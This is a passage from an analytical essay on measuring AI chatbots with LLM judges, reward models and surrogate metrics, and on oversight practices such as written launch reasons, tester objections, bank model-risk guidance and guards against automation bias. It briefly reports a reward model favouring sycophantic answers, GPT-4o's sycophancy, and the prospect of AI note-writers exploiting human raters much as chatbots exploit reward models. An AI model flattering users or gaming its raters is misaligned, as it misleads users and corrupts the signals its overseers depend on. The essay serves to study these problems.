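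Dorner and colleagues' experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, the factor stayed below two except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The earlier studies they reviewed rarely found a gain above 50%.

A more recent comparison suggests that judging preferences is still hard for models. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had GPT-5.2 label about 55,000 chatbot comparisons that people had already judged, and the model agreed with them 68% of the time. If those comparisons had no ties and split evenly between the two sides, adding the model's labels to the human ones would improve an estimate no more than collecting 16% more human labels would.

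The limit has important exceptions. Judging may be much easier than doing the task, as when a grader has the correct answer. A company may sell a small, cheap model and judge it with the best one available, which can make the judge more accurate than the model. It also helps somewhat if the judge gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The same mathematics applies to human raters whose judgments differ from those of the experts or users a company cares about, so crowd workers can be equally poor value.

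### When a machine can replace an annotator

Some teams want to stop using annotators altogether once an LLM judge has proved reliable. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a test of whether the judge can replace them. It requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that several of them have labeled.

The test sets aside one person at a time. Say the three are Ana, Ben and Carla. With Ana set aside, the researchers check, for each item, whether she or the machine agrees better with Ben and Carla, counting a tie in favor of both. They repeat this for Ben and for Carla. Because people cost more, the test lets the machine trail each person by a set margin, which Calderon and colleagues put at 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. The machine "wins" against a person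 if it does significantly better than that margin requires, after a correction for running several tests. It passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

A machine can pass the test even if it is worse than the people it is compared with. Suppose Ana does at least as well as the machine on 85% of items, and the machine does at least as well as Ana on 75%. The machine is ten points behind, but given enough items, the test would still count this as a win for the machine if Ana were an expert.

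Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where the task was to choose between two chatbot conversations, which is also what reward models learn to do. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of items there but won against none of the experts in the main test. Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested could replace annotators for judging color, but they did poorly on shape.

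These were 2024 models, so newer ones might pass where they failed. A model can also fail because the annotators disagree too much for the test to show reliably whether the model or a given annotator is closer to the rest. Even a clear pass is evidence only at the output level of Schultzberg's table, so it supports replacing the next hired annotator but not the A/B test.

### Early signals and late outcomes

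Sometimes the outcome a company cares about takes months to measure. Suppose it wants to know whether a change affects how many users are still active after 90 days, and people join the experiment over twelve weeks. Four months after the start, the company knows the final outcome for only about a third of them. For the rest, it has early signals, such as activity in the first week. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) compares seven ways of estimating the change's effect in this situation.

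The surrogate index and PPI++ both learn from the early users how first-week activity relates to the final outcome, then predict that outcome for everybody. The surrogate index treats the predictions as if they were real outcomes, while PPI++ corrects them with the outcomes already known. Chen simulated cases in which the early signal captured the whole effect of the change and the company knew 5 to 20% of the outcomes. The surrogate index had a fifth to a third of the error of an estimate based on known outcomes alone, while PPI++ had about 70 to 75% of it.

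The surrogate index fails when a change affects the final outcome in a way the early signal misses. A friendlier chatbot might keep people active in the first week but make them tired of it by the third month. Chen tested whether a team could detect such a failure by checking whether the two methods disagree. With 10,000 users, the check usually missed the problem when 9% to 37% of the effect bypassed the early signal, even though a bypass of that size made the surrogate index's margins of error badly wrong. With 100,000 users, the range was 3% to 16%, so a larger experiment can detect smaller failures, but it also takes a smaller failure to make its margins of error badly wrong.

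The same thing happened with real data from an email-marketing experiment on 64,000 customers. Chen hid most of the purchases and tested how well each method recovered the effect. The surrogate index was off by 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time. The check flagged a problem in just 11% of cases.

Chen recommends choosing PPI++ as the main analysis before seeing the results, and treating the check as a warning that can miss problems. But PPI++ needs known outcomes that represent everyone, and the first people to join may differ from those who come later. It also needs enough known outcomes. In a 30,000-user sample from an advertising experiment where purchases were rare, its 95% intervals contained the right answer only 85% of the time.

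Serious harms from chatbots are rarer still. OpenAI put the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%, so a random check of 400 users would include about 0.3 of them on average. If a machine judge misreads those users' conversations, a sample of that size will almost never contain enough examples to correct it.

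## Practices that keep human judgment in the decision

The statistical checks described so far help only if someone is able and willing to hold back a release when a check fails. Companies, regulators and researchers have devised several practices meant to keep people able and willing to do so. Hardly anyone has tested these practices inside an AI company, so most of the evidence comes from accounting experiments, banking and a Wall Street trading room.

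### Choosing the goal and changing the measure

After finding that pay tied to a single measure encourages surrogation, Choi and colleagues tested whether managers surrogate less when they help set the strategy that a measure represents. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), managers who selected the strategy did surrogate less, but deliberating about it without selecting it made no detectable difference.

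*Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*, a 2019 Harvard Business Review article by Michael Harris and Bill Tayler (excerpted on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's website), argues that employees need to help develop a company's strategy, not just attend briefings and see signs about it. If an executive sets a 60% "user satisfaction" target for a chatbot and then holds a workshop on what satisfaction means, the product team can discuss the goal but can't choose it. The team would have a real choice if it could decide whether the chatbot should mainly solve people's problems or be pleasant to talk to, and the company then picked measures to match.

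This gives the executive less control, and two teams may choose conflicting goals. The benefit probably also fades as people leave, because a product manager who inherits the target did not choose it. A company that wants this protection would have to revisit the choice from time to time.

People can also help by adjusting the measure. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), by Wang, Cheng and Chang, reports an experiment on new-product investments that varied whether managers used a flexible measurement system and how quickly their business environment changed. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment changed more quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another.

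UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* illustrates the idea with a car company that measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. Under a flexible system, managers who notice that customers care more about after-sales service can add a measure of that. The three researchers think this works because having to ask whether a measure still fits reminds people that it is not the same as the strategy.

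Regular review of measures is relevant to AI products because they change quickly. One of Meta's reward models, for example, lost most of its accuracy within a month. But a team that can change its own measure can also pick one that makes its results look better. A company could guard against this by letting teams add measures freely while requiring them to keep reporting the old ones for a few releases. The review stops being useful if it becomes a quarterly form on which everyone ticks "no change".

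### Written reasons and the power to block a launch

People judged by a number may also resist it better if they can explain themselves. Bentley (2019) tested this in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting* with experienced chess players who bet on unfinished games. Strategic Finance's *Let me explain!* describes the procedure.

Players saw ten positions in each of three phases, along with the material count, a simple measure of which side has more valuable pieces left. Chess software gives a better measure, the engine score, which also accounts for where the pieces stand. White might have an engine score of 4.34 and a material lead of 4 in one game, and a score of 4.36 with no material lead in another, because the whole advantage is positional. A good player should bet about the same on both, so Bentley measured bias by how much more people bet on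 games of the first type.

The players bet for themselves in the first and third phases. In the second, they bet for a boss who divided a bonus among four players. The boss saw the bets and the material counts but not the boards or the results. Every player wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only some knew the boss would read their explanations.

Players whose explanations went unread shifted their bets toward material when they worked for the boss. They stayed biased in the third phase, when they had no one left to impress and the bias could only cost them money. Players whose explanations the boss read kept betting much as they had at the start. Since both groups wrote explanations, writing alone can't account for the difference. The boss couldn't verify the explanations, so it seems to have been enough that someone with power over the bonus would read them.

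The players were experts who could see what the material count left out. A product manager may not know what a reward model misses, and would then have little to explain. Reports also take time to write and read. Strategic Finance suggests that a company that can't produce them all the time could use them when it introduces a new measure.

A launch review could also require written reasons. If expert testers object to a version, the company would hold it back unless a named executive explains in writing why she is overruling them, and both the testers and her superiors read her explanation. Before its April 2025 update, OpenAI had no rule for handling such objections, and it later promised to give hands-on testing more weight. Bentley's experiment supports requiring written reasons more than it supports the testers' veto. The evidence for the veto is mostly cases like OpenAI's, where testers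 did not have one.

If one tester can veto a version, she may block more sound versions than faulty ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 versions have a serious fault, and a tester objects to 70% of the faulty versions and 20% of the sound ones. She will object to 7 faulty versions and 18 sound ones, so 28% of her objections will be right. If the company required two testers to object independently, they would block about five faulty versions and four sound ones. That ratio is much better, but about half of the faulty versions would get through.

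A less demanding rule is to let one tester's objection delay a launch for a few days. The tester shares the conversations that bothered her, and the team checks whether the new version behaves that way more often than the old one.

This practice can weaken over time. The executive may start giving a stock reason about strong metrics and acceptable risk, and testers who are overruled every time will stop objecting. A company can slow this down by checking how the versions it released over testers' objections turned out.

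### Turning a reward model into sentences

People can challenge a score more easily when they can see what it rewards. Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method for showing this, called Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO). It produced the criteria quoted earlier, which compared ordinary users with policy experts.

In each round, a language model writes candidate rubrics. A machine judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers that the reward model has already scored. A rubric does well if the judge's verdicts match the reward model's, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the successful ones. The language model's next instructions also include feedback on which rubrics worked.

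ARGO uses KL divergence to compare the judge's probabilities with the reward model's. If the reward model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, a rubric that produces a judge probability of 75% has a divergence of 0.007, while one that produces 40% has a divergence of 0.33. The search favors low divergence, so it selects for rubrics that reproduce the strength of the reward model's preference.

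Judges using the learned rubrics predicted the choices of the reward model trained on ordinary users with about 76% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The rubrics therefore capture much of the reward model's behavior, but not all of it. Rubrics that ARGO learned from users' raw choices reached only about 64% accuracy, probably because the reward model had smoothed out some of the noise in those choices.

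The rubrics showed that the reward model for ordinary users scored answers higher when they accepted the user's premise than when they questioned it, and that it rewarded a confident tone that confirmed the user's view. Sodhi and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy in GPT-4o. If the people reviewing the April 2025 update had read a description like that of the new reward signal, the uneasy testers might have had something specific to cite. The rubrics also showed that another reward model, which scored web pages, gave a higher score to a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken.

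A rubric can also make a reward model look more orderly than it is. Early rubrics for the policy experts had detailed caps and overrides, such as a maximum overall score for answers with invented citations. Later versions dropped most of these rules and matched the reward model better. A reader might well have trusted the early versions more because they were precise.

The missing quarter matters most when a company uses the rubric to approve a reward model for training. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including habits that aren't in any rubric, which could easily include needless goodbyes. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether deleting an unwanted criterion would produce a better chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues' work on bias substitution gives reason to doubt that it would, since their length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate.

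Reading a rubric takes minutes, but somebody has to rerun the search each time the company retrains the reward model. Otherwise reviewers will approve a description of a model that is no longer in use.

### Independent challenge in banks

Banks have for decades used models to make consequential decisions, and their regulators have written down how people should question those models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US agencies, replaced guidance from 2011 and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

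Its central idea is "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". OpenAI's testers in April 2025 had expertise and were evidently independent enough to dislike a version that was popular with users, but they lacked the standing to get it changed.

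The guidance also calls for outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened. For a reward model, this would mean recording predicted win rates alongside A/B test results. When a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the guidance recommends using outcomes to evaluate that judgment too.

Other parts of the guidance address problems that AI companies have had. Banks should normally validate a model before using it. If an urgent need prevents this, they should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The guidance warns that even an accurate model can be risky when used for a purpose it wasn't built for, such as using predicted hearts to measure satisfaction. It also asks banks to consider the combined risk of all their models, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions.

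The guidance sets out principles and does not measure how often challenge prevents a loss. Banks that ignore it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a machine judge, which is a generative model, even at a bank. It might cover a reward model that only outputs a score.

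The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that regulators were right to remove rules that did not fit large language models but took a risk by not replacing them. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks about effective challenge. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, has since given its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

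The OCC's framework (2026) suggests matching the strength of controls to the harm a system could do, regardless of how advanced it is. A simple program that can send payments may need more oversight than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a crude reward model used to decide releases deserves more scrutiny than an excellent one that only helps a team choose what to test.

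Effective challenge requires people skilled enough to have built the model, and AI companies would usually rather assign those people to build the next one. The practice is also easy to fake, because a company can appoint a validation team and file its reports without changing any models. The Federal Reserve's guidance says that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, regardless of organizational structure. An outsider could ask how many models the challengers have changed or stopped in the past year.

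### When models agree for the wrong reason

A company can also use disagreement between models as a reason to look again. Beunza and Stark (2012), in *From dissonance to resonance*, studied traders who routinely did this. The two sociologists visited the trading room of a large investment bank more than 60 times between 1999 and 2003, focusing on its merger arbitrage desk.

Merger arbitrageurs bet on whether an announced takeover will go through. If it does, the target company's shares rise to the offer price, and if it fails, they usually fall back to around where they were before. The current price therefore reveals how likely other traders think the deal is. Leaving aside interest and the time until the deal closes,

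implied probability = (current price − price without the deal) / (offer price − price without the deal)

Suppose a share cost $20 before a takeover offer of $30 and now trades at $28. That price implies a chance of success of (28 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 80%. If a trader's own estimate is 95%, either she has found a bargain or other people know about an obstacle she has missed, so she looks for one before betting more.

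The habit depends on traders forming their own opinion first. The desk's senior trader, whom Beunza and Stark call Max, kept a database of past mergers because he considered memory "very deceiving". He also objected when the manager wanted to move his desk near the sales staff, who were always telling clients that deals would happen. If Max had absorbed their optimism, he would have learned less from comparing his estimate with other people's.

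The check failed in 2001, when the European Commission forced General Electric and Honeywell to cancel their merger. Arbitrageurs lost $2.9 billion, including $6 million at the bank Beunza and Stark studied. They attribute the loss to what they call resonance. When enough traders overlook the same obstacle, their bets push up the price and the implied probability of the merger. Each trader then checks her estimate against the market, finds that the two match, and becomes more confident.

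Beunza and Stark were not in the trading room when the deal collapsed, so they reconstructed events from interviews and other historical data. One failed merger can't show that the traders' estimates were wrong, since deals with a 90% chance of success still fail one time in ten. But the mechanism Beunza and Stark describe is simple arithmetic, and it applies to machine judges too.

Suppose two judges each pick the worse of two chatbot versions 20% of the time. The table compares judges whose errors are unrelated with judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because they learned from similar data.

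| Errors | How often the judges disagree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 32% | 6% |
| Correlated at 0.6 | 13% | 16% |

The correlated judges disagree less than half as often, so they give the team fewer reasons to look again. They seem more reliable, but when they agree, they are wrong nearly three times as often.

A second judge is therefore most useful when it learns from a different source, such as users' behavior if the first learned from hired annotators. Meta uses a version of this practice for its social chatbots. It scores two kinds of conversation, drawn from different sources of prompts, with one reward model and treats a large gap between the win rates as a warning sign. Investigating disagreements takes time, and a team that finds them annoying may retrain one judge on the other's labels. That would end the disagreements by leading both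 judges to make the same mistakes.

### Machines draft and people decide

An organization can also let AI do most of the work and leave the final decision to people. The OCC says it prepared its own framework with AI's help, then had a human review, edit and approve it. On the social network X, many people share the decision. Its Community Notes program lets users add context to misleading posts, and in July 2025 X began letting AI systems propose notes too, but people still decide which notes appear by rating them.

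A note on X needs more than a majority of raters to find it helpful. X estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, then estimates how helpful the note is after accounting for viewpoint. Suppose 80 of a note's 100 raters belong to one camp and 90% of them find it helpful, while only 20% of the other 20 raters do. Overall, 76% of raters find the note helpful. In a simplified version of X's method, its score is 55%, the midpoint between the two camps' rates, so a note that mostly pleases the larger camp gains little from that camp's size.

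This arrangement keeps the decision with people, but their attention is limited and most proposed notes never appear. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a proposal by researchers at X and several universities, warns that AI could produce more notes than people can rate, and that a polished but inaccurate note might persuade raters. If AI writers learn from the ratings, as the proposal suggests, they could exploit raters' weaknesses as chatbots exploit a reward model's.

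Most launch reports could keep track of who disagrees, as Community Notes does. A win rate of 57% could mean 57% with every group of users, or 62% with nine tenths of users and 12% with the rest.

Reporting results by group takes little work when the company already knows which group each rating came from, but the figures for small groups are less precise. If 200 of 2,000 comparisons come from the minority, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. With 20 groups, at least one will probably look significantly worse by chance. Executives may also glance at the group results and go on deciding by the average. A company can prevent this by agreeing in advance that someone must investigate if a version scores below a set level with any large group.

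### When human review becomes a formality

All these practices assume that people will notice what a score misses. Ben Green, a policy scholar, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for such oversight and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Such a policy can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and the person assigned to watch the algorithm may take the blame when it fails. Green thinks an agency should have to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts the algorithm.

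Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice, support his concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Expertise reduced this effect but did not eliminate it, as the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

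Reviewers can commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing its suggestion. Participants liked these designs less than simpler ones. At an AI company, testers could write their verdict on a new version before they see its win rate. Max similarly protected his judgment by staying away from the sales desk.

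A company can also test its reviewers. If someone approves 396 of 400 answers that a machine judge has already passed, either the judge is very good or the reviewer has stopped reading. The company can find out which by adding 20 answers that it knows have serious faults. A reviewer who approves 16 of them is providing little protection. Airport security uses this method when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. The planted answers have to look natural, or reviewers will learn to spot them and read the rest less carefully.

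Human judgments are also noisy. The people who saw the same pair again changed their minds about a third of the time. Asking several people reduces this noise. If each tester has a 70% chance of recognizing the better version, a majority of five will be right 84% of the time, provided they judge independently. Discussing the versions first would make their errors more alike, and adding testers won't correct a bias they all share.

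A company that records each tester's verdicts alongside later A/B results and user complaints will gradually learn whose unease justifies delaying a release. It won't have those results for versions that testers block, unless it runs small live tests of some of them anyway.
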